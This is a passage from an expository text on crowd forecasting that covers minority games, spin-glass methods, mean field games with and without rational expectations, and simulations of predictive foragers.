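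Below the transition, agents can't predict the winning side from the histories they remember. In Savit and colleagues' game with m = 4, side 1 won half the time after each of the 16 possible histories, and no agent won more than half its rounds in the long run. The record still contained a pattern, but an agent would have had to remember five rounds to use it. Above the transition, some histories favour one side, and some agents win more than half the time.

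When Challet and Zhang put 1,001 agents with memories from 1 to 10 in the same minority game, those with longer memories did better as a group, though the advantage levelled off at a memory of about 6. In another version, they repeatedly replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best. The swings in attendance became smaller if the copies sometimes received a new strategy. If the copies were exact, the population became so uniform that the swings were very large, because, as in the bar, a rule that works for one agent fails when everyone follows it.

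### What statistical physics contributes

Simulations can show that a transition exists, but physicists could also calculate where it is, because the game resembles a spin glass. An agent with two strategies is like a spin that can point up or down. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* lists three similarities:

- The strategies are random but fixed at the start, like the random interactions between the spins in a particular piece of material. Physicists call this quenched disorder.
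- Not everyone can win, just as the spins in a spin glass can't satisfy all their interactions at once.
- Each agent responds only to the total A, which depends on everyone, so physicists can use methods designed for systems in which every part interacts with every other.

These methods average over all the ways of assigning strategies to agents, so one calculation describes a typical large crowd.

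The calculation also identifies what learning does to the crowd as a whole. Let ⟨A | h⟩ be the average of A in rounds that follow history h. The predictability of the game is

H = average over all histories h of ⟨A | h⟩².

If side 1 is usually too crowded after a particular history, strategies that choose side 0 after that history gain points, and agents who switch to them make the two sides more equal. Challet and colleagues proved that this process minimizes H in the long run, much as a physical system settles into its lowest-energy state.

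No agent tries to minimise H, and a low H doesn't mean that the group does well. If A is always 5 after some history, that history adds 25 to both H and σ². If A instead alternates between 5 and −5 after that history, the history adds nothing to H but still adds 25 to σ². Learning removes predictable errors but may leave large unpredictable ones.

A rough count explains why there is a transition. For H to be zero, A must average zero after each of the 2ᵐ histories, which makes 2ᵐ conditions. The agents can meet these conditions by adjusting how often they use each of their two strategies. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found that above the transition some agents stop adjusting and always use the same strategy. According to the exact solution, about 66% of agents have stopped adjusting at the transition. The number still adjusting, about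 34% of the crowd, equals the number of histories, so there is one adjustable agent for each condition. In a larger crowd, the agents can meet every condition and H stays at zero. The solution also gives a σ²/N of about 0.11 at the transition, so typical swings are about a third as large as they would be if the agents tossed coins.

Challet and colleagues made the problem solvable by drawing each round's history at random, instead of using the true record of winning sides, and by making payoffs proportional to A. Simulations of the original game behave much like this simplified version. The solution is less complete below the transition, where the final state depends on the agents' initial scores and the swings depend on how sharply the agents respond to differences in score.

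### Agents who allow for their own effect

In round 1 of the three-agent game, Ann's "copy" strategy wrongly received a virtual point. If she had used it, she would have joined Carol on side 0 and still lost, because Bob would have been alone on side 1. Bob's "always 0" strategy received its point through the same mistake. If both agents had accounted for their own effect on the outcome, neither strategy would have gained a point and neither agent would have switched. Ann and Bob would have stayed on side 1 and Carol on side 0 in every round. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither Ann nor Bob could win by moving, and it always produces one winner, the most possible with three agents.

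In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina analysed large crowds of agents who ignore their own effect on the total when they score unused strategies. Write each choice as a = +1 or −1, let B be the sum of the other agents' choices, and let the payoff be −a(B + a), so the minority gains and the majority loses. Suppose an agent plays a, and its unused strategy recommended −a. The agent credits the unused strategy with a(B + a) = aB + 1. The strategy would really have earned a(B − a) = aB − 1, so the agent overrates it by 2.

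An error of 2 matters even though A is typically about 10 when a crowd of 101 chooses by coin toss. The effects of A on a strategy's score mostly cancel out over many rounds, but the error always favours the strategy the agent isn't using. The agent therefore keeps switching to strategies that then do worse than their records suggested.

Two random strategies disagree after half the histories, so an agent overrates the unused one by 1 per round on average. An agent can roughly correct for this by adding a bonus η of 1 to the strategy it has just used. Marsili and colleagues found that agents who do this come close to a Nash equilibrium, as do agents who know exactly what each strategy would have earned. Each agent settles on one strategy, and the swings become smaller. When there are as many histories as agents, the exact solution gives a σ²/N of about 0.35 for agents who ignore their own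 effect. At a Nash equilibrium, the estimated lower limit is 0.19, and simulations come close to such estimates.

Below the transition, even a tiny bonus reduces σ²/N substantially. Without a bonus, many states have H = 0 and the agents can drift among them, so a slight preference for staying with the current strategy is enough to select states with much smaller swings. Above the transition, the swings shrink gradually as the bonus increases.

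If agents ignore their own effect on the outcome, giving everyone many more strategies eventually brings the swings back to the level they would have if everyone chose by coin toss, even though each agent has a reason to want more strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, where agents allow for their effect, extra strategies make the swings smaller.

The resemblance to a spin glass also depends on whether agents allow for their own effect. Agents who ignore it minimise H, which is simpler than the energy of a spin glass because it has only one minimum, or a single connected set of equally good ones. Agents who allow for it minimise σ² instead, which has a huge number of separate minima, as the energy of a spin glass does. The agents' initial scores determine which minimum they reach. Unlike a spin, whose response to its surroundings is fixed by physical laws, an agent responds differently if it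 realises that it is part of the crowd it is forecasting.

### Regulars and people in laboratories

Agents can also avoid the mistake by scoring only the actions they take. *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) models El Farol customers who become more likely to repeat an action the better it has turned out for them. They learn how crowded the bar was only when they go. Whitehead proved that they eventually divide into regulars who always go and others who almost never do. Regulars usually have a good time, whereas an occasional visitor often makes the bar too full. The endless turnover in Arthur's simulation therefore results from how his agents learn and is not a necessary feature of the problem.

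Laboratory experiments with similar games support parts of each account. In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and colleagues published in 2007, groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road. The average numbers on each road were very close to these, but people were still switching roads at the end. The players in Helbing and colleagues' route experiment kept switching too.

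Economists have found much the same in market entry games, in which players decide whether to enter a market that pays less the more people enter. The average number of entrants is close to the equilibrium number. Only some players become regulars who always make the same choice, while others seem to choose at random. Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport reported in 1998 that the average approached equilibrium faster when players had more information.

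An average close to equilibrium is weak evidence for any of these theories, because coin tossers with the right bias, Arthur's agents and Whitehead's regulars would all produce it. The amount of switching is more informative. Selten and colleagues found that people who changed roads more often earned less, and Challet and Zhang found the same pattern among simulated agents. We would expect this if people overrate the option they didn't choose. But people may also switch because they are earning little, so the correlation alone can't show that they neglect their own effect on the outcome.

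## How looking ahead changes the equations of a crowd

Agents in the minority game choose one round at a time, using the results of earlier rounds. A household saving for retirement has to plan years ahead, and how well its plan works depends on what other households do in those years. Mean field game theory is a mathematical theory of large crowds whose members plan in this way. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced it in 2006, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed the same idea independently. The theory adapts an equation that physicists use for large numbers of particles.

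### A crowd of particles

Imagine a very large number of particles on a line. Let m(x, t) be their density at position x and time t, so that the area under m between two positions is the share of particles there. A particle at x drifts with a velocity b(x, m), which depends on its position and on the density of the others, and it also jitters at random. The density then follows

∂m/∂t = −∂(b·m)/∂x + ν ∂²m/∂x².

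The left side is the rate at which the density at x changes. On the right, b·m is the flow of particles past x, so the first term lowers the density wherever more particles leave than arrive. The second term describes how jitter of strength ν spreads the particles out. Physicists call this a mean field model because each particle responds to the density as a whole, not to each of the others separately.

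One solves the equation by starting from the initial density m₀, computing the velocities, moving the density forward by a small time step and repeating. The calculation requires no information about later times.

Olivier Guéant, Lasry and Lions explain in *Mean Field Games and Applications* (2011) that this isn't enough for people because, unlike passive gas particles, they choose strategies and take account of what others will do.

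### A meeting that starts when enough people arrive

They illustrate this with a meeting that starts only when a set share of the participants has arrived. Suppose the announced time is 11:00 and the meeting starts once three quarters of a large group are there, but never before 11:00. Each person aims for some arrival time and misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Arriving after 11:00 costs her 1 per minute in reputation, missing part of the meeting costs another 1 per minute, and waiting for it to start also costs 1 per minute. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

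Aiming slightly later makes her more likely to be late but shortens her expected wait. Her best choice balances the two:

P(arrives after 11:00) + P(arrives after the start) = P(arrives before the start).

She therefore needs to predict the start time, which depends on when everyone arrives. The table gives all times in minutes after 11:00.

| Expected start | Arrival time people aim for | Actual start |
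|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.3 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | −2.7 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | −1.7 | 5.1 |
| 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

The first three rows show people correcting their forecast each time, and the last row shows the fixed point, where people aim for exactly 11:00. Half of them therefore arrive after 11:00, a quarter after the start and three quarters before it. These shares satisfy the condition, since 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If the meeting instead requires 90% of the group, it starts 21 minutes late. It would start 13 minutes late if people still aimed for 11:00. The other 8 minutes come from people expecting a late start and so aiming to arrive later.

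Guéant, Lasry and Lions prove that there is exactly one fixed point if the rules set a latest possible start, all three costs are positive and everyone's arrival is somewhat uncertain. Without the cost to reputation, people in the example would aim for the expected start, and it would take another 6.7 minutes for three quarters of them to arrive. Each correction would delay the start by another 6.7 minutes until it reached the latest time allowed.

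### An equation that runs backward

In the meeting example each person makes a single choice. In most mean field games she chooses a velocity at every moment until a final time T. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, set out the standard equations. If moving along a line at velocity α costs ½α² per unit of time, the equations are

ρu − ∂u/∂t = f(x, m) + ½(∂u/∂x)² + ν ∂²u/∂x², with u(x, T) = V(x, m(T)),

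∂m/∂t = −∂(m · ∂u/∂x)/∂x + ν ∂²m/∂x², with m(x, 0) = m₀(x).

The symbols m, m₀ and ν mean the same as before, with people in place of particles. The others are:

- u(x, t) is the value of being at x at time t, meaning the total discounted reward a person can expect from then on if she moves as well as possible.
- f(x, m) is the reward per unit of time for being at x when the crowd has density m.
- ρ is the rate at which she discounts later rewards.
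- V(x, m(T)) is the reward for finishing at x, given the final density.
- ∂u/∂x is the slope of the value, which shows how much she would gain by being slightly further to the right.

Moving at velocity α gains her α · ∂u/∂x per unit of time, minus a penalty of ½α². The net gain is largest when α equals ∂u/∂x, where it is ½(∂u/∂x)², the squared term in the first equation.

The second equation is the particle equation with ∂u/∂x in place of b. A person's velocity therefore depends on u, which includes everything she expects until T, whereas a particle's velocity depends on the present density. The only value of u given directly is its final value, V, so the first equation is solved backward from T.

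Neither equation can be solved alone, because the value depends on the future density and the density depends on how people respond to the value. The usual method is to guess the future path of the density, solve backward in time for the value u along that path, move the crowd forward using that u, and compare the result with the guess. A solution is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning a path that the procedure returns unchanged.

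Suppose the people are heading for a concert and the organisers decide to move the stage. This changes V, so people walk differently as soon as they hear of the change. In a crowd of particles, a change in conditions at time T affects nothing before T.

Lasry and Lions showed that the equations have only one solution under a monotonicity condition, which roughly requires that people prefer less crowded places. If people prefer crowded places, there may be several solutions, just as expecting a bank run and expecting calm can each be self-fulfilling.

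### What agents may know about the future

Although the value equation runs backward in time, a person can respond to random pushes only after she receives them. Moll and Ryzhik explicitly impose this condition, called non-anticipation.

She knows the probabilities of future pushes and how everyone else will respond to theirs. If the pushes are independent, they average out in a very large crowd, so the path of the density is certain. She can therefore know where the crowd will be at every later time, though not where she or any other individual will be.

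This amounts to assuming rational expectations. Moll and Ryzhik argue that every mean field game they know of in the mathematical literature makes this assumption, usually without stating it. They distinguish it from rationality, which requires only that people maximise something, so a rational person can choose the best response to a wrong forecast.

In Muth's model, firms only have to predict a price correctly on average. Here each person has to know how people at every position will behave, and use this to calculate how the whole crowd will move.

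### Shocks that hit everyone

The calculation becomes much harder if some shocks hit everyone at once, as a recession does. Such shocks don't average out, so the future density is uncertain. A person then needs a plan for every density that might arise, and the value function becomes U(x, z, m, t), where z is the state of whatever affects everyone. Since the density m has a value at each of infinitely many positions, U has infinitely many inputs. Mathematicians call the equation for U the Master equation.

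Approximating m doesn't help much. If we divide people into 10 groups by wealth and round each group's share to a multiple of 10%, there are already 92,378 possible distributions. With 100 groups and shares in whole percentages, there are about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸.

In most economic models people don't care about the distribution itself. Moll and Ryzhik give an example in which households care about the rest of the economy only because it determines the interest rate and the wage. With average wealth K, average income L and a productivity shock z, the interest rate is

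½eᶻ√(L/K).

Today's interest rate depends only on averages, but forecasting next year's rate requires knowing how wealth is distributed. Suppose every household in one economy has a wealth of 4, while in another half have 0 and half have 8. Average wealth is the same in both, and so is today's interest rate. But rich and poor households generally save different shares of their income, so next year's average wealth is likely to differ. Households with rational expectations therefore have to forecast the entire distribution of wealth to forecast two prices.

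In a companion essay, *The trouble with rational expectations in heterogeneous agent models*, Moll (2025) argues that this assumption is unrealistic and that macroeconomists should replace it. Moll and Ryzhik add that solving the Master equation is the best policy only for someone who knows that everyone else is solving it too, and that otherwise it may do harm.

### Acting on a path that may be wrong

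Their alternative lets people act on a perceived path, which may differ from the true one:

1. At time t, people observe the present density or prices and forecast the future from there, using whatever rule they believe in.
2. They solve the value equation backward along the forecast path and choose their velocities.
3. The crowd moves, usually not quite as they expected. They observe the result and make a new forecast.

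Economists call this a temporary equilibrium, an idea from the 1930s. People still respond to the true present and choose the best plan given their forecast, but the forecast doesn't have to match what people go on to do. Rational expectations are the special case in which the forecast is always correct.

If the forecasting rule doesn't depend on the value function, nobody has to search for a path that comes true when people forecast it and act on it, because each forecast leads straight to a plan. If people forecast prices directly, their value function depends on a few prices instead of a whole distribution, even when there are common shocks. The actual density still follows its own equation, but only the economist simulating the crowd needs to solve it.

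The disadvantage is that people can keep making the same mistake forever. Moll and Ryzhik therefore suggest adaptive learning, in which people might, for example, average past prices as in the cobweb market. People in these models keep revising their rule, but they always plan as if they won't revise it again.

Moll and Ryzhik propose a way to build models but don't test it against data. Such a model's predictions depend on the forecasting rule the modeler chooses, whereas assuming rational expectations leaves no such choice.

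### Crowds that know only their past

Forward-forward mean field games use only the past to represent the future. Mathematicians first used them to approximate the state a crowd settles into. *Forward-Forward Mean Field Games in Mathematical Modeling with Application to Opinion Formation* (Festa, Göttlich and Ricciardi, 2024) proposes them as models of stubborn or traditional behaviour, for example among voters.

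The agents expect the past to repeat itself in reverse. An agent that has observed the crowd for ten days expects tomorrow's density to match yesterday's, and the density in a week to match that of a week ago. A discount rate λ gives more distant times less weight. If λ is 0.1 per day, the density from a week ago has about half the weight of the present density, and the density from a month ago has about 5%.

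Because the expected future is a mirror image of the past, reversing time in the value equation makes it run forward:

∂u/∂t + λu = f(x, m) + ½(∂u/∂x)² + ν ∂²u/∂x², with u(x, 0) = u₀(x).

Both equations now start from initial data, so one can solve them step by step, as with particles. Festa and colleagues prove that the equations have exactly one solution if the functions are smooth enough and there is random motion everywhere. They don't need to assume that people dislike crowds, because agents who look only at the past can't coordinate on one of several self-fulfilling futures. They acknowledge that the model is not strictly a game, since the agents' plans ignore how the crowd will actually move.

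The change of sign in front of ∂u/∂t has a large effect on the crowd's behaviour. Suppose people stand almost evenly along a line at density M, apart from a small ripple n, and that the reward for standing somewhere is −g times the density there. Without random motion or discounting, and ignoring terms too small to matter, the two kinds of crowd follow

∂²n/∂t² = −gM ∂²n/∂x² if agents foresee the true path, and

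∂²n/∂t² = gM ∂²n/∂x² if agents mirror the past.

The second is the equation for waves on a string. The table shows how much of the original crowding remains in places that started too full. It assumes that the final time is 3, in units where the wave takes 2π to complete a cycle, and that agents begin or end with no preference between places.

| Time | Agents foresee the path | Agents mirror the past |
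|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 54% |
| 2 | 15% | −42% |
| 3 | 10% | −99% |

Agents with foresight spread out and then stop moving, while those who mirror the past keep moving towards places that used to be empty, even after these have filled up. By time 3, nearly all the crowding is in the places that were emptiest at the start.

Random motion and discounting both damp these swings. Gomes, Nurbekyan and Sedjro (2016), in *One-dimensional forward-forward mean-field games*, proved that such crowds eventually settle in a class of one-dimensional games with random motion. Without random motion, they found solutions in which the density develops sudden jumps. *One-dimensional, forward-forward mean-field games with congestion* (2017) constructs crowds that travel forever without settling, in games where the density also affects how hard it is to move. Whether a crowd that learns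 only from its past settles depends on the details of the model, and Festa and colleagues note that there is no general proof.

Their model also makes a strong assumption about psychology. If voters have been drifting to the right for a month, its agents expect them to drift back. But most people in the Amsterdam experiment's positive-feedback markets expected trends to continue.

### Five thousand foragers

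Standard mean field games assume that the crowd has found a consistent forecast. *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms* (Rupprecht and Vural, 2016) simulates agents who have to search for one. Its 5,000 foragers move at a constant speed around a square and eat a resource that spreads by diffusion. Non-predictive foragers head in whichever direction the resource increases fastest. Predictive foragers are drawn towards places that are rich now or will be within a time τ, counting only places they could reach by then. At their speed, a τ of 0.03 means looking ahead over 3% of the square's width.

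What will be left to eat depends on where the other foragers go, so the predictors work it out in rounds:

1. They calculate what would happen if everyone simply climbed the gradient.
2. They return everyone to the start and work out where each predictor would go, given the resource levels from the previous calculation.
3. They calculate how the resource would change if everyone moved that way, and use the result for the next round.

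A consistent forecast would be a set of paths that didn't change from one round to the next. The paths never converged exactly, and they changed more between rounds when τ was larger. When all 5,000 foragers were predictors, they ate less the further ahead they looked.

Videos of the simulation show why. A predictor heads for a smaller peak of food that it expects to be less crowded, but the predictors around it make the same calculation and choose the same peak. In the next round they all predict the crowd there and choose another peak, much like customers who share a forecast for the El Farol bar.

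Prediction did help when few foragers used it. In a mixed population with two peaks of food, a small group of predictors ate more per head than the gradient climbers. Looking further ahead increased this advantage, but it shrank as the number of predictors grew. With τ = 0.03, predictors did worse than the gradient climbers once there were more than about 1,850 of them, or 37% of the population. With τ = 0.1, the limit was about 1,650, or 33%. A large number of predictors change the food supply enough to make their own forecasts wrong, while a few barely affect it.

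In two runs with 500 predictors and τ = 0.05, eight rounds of prediction improved the predictors' share of the food by only 0.51% and 0.98%. Adding random motion made them do worse, even though it might have stopped them from all choosing the same peak.

The exact limits depend on many modelling choices, including the layout of the food, the foragers' speed and the rule that attracts them to food. Predictors in the model also know where everyone is and who else is predicting. Rupprecht and Vural acknowledge that theirs is one of infinitely many possible models, that a better method might find consistent paths, and that for some starting conditions no such paths may exist.

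Failure to converge doesn't show that a consistent forecast is impossible, since the pollster with a steep feedback map could still solve for one. The foragers also discard their old forecast completely in every round, as naive cobweb farmers do, whereas farmers who average past prices converge in the same market. Rupprecht and Vural expect the instability in any system of strongly linked predictors with conflicting interests. Their claim is probably too broad, since people in the Amsterdam experiment's negative-feedback markets were all forecasting one another's effect on the price, yet most of those markets settled within ten periods.
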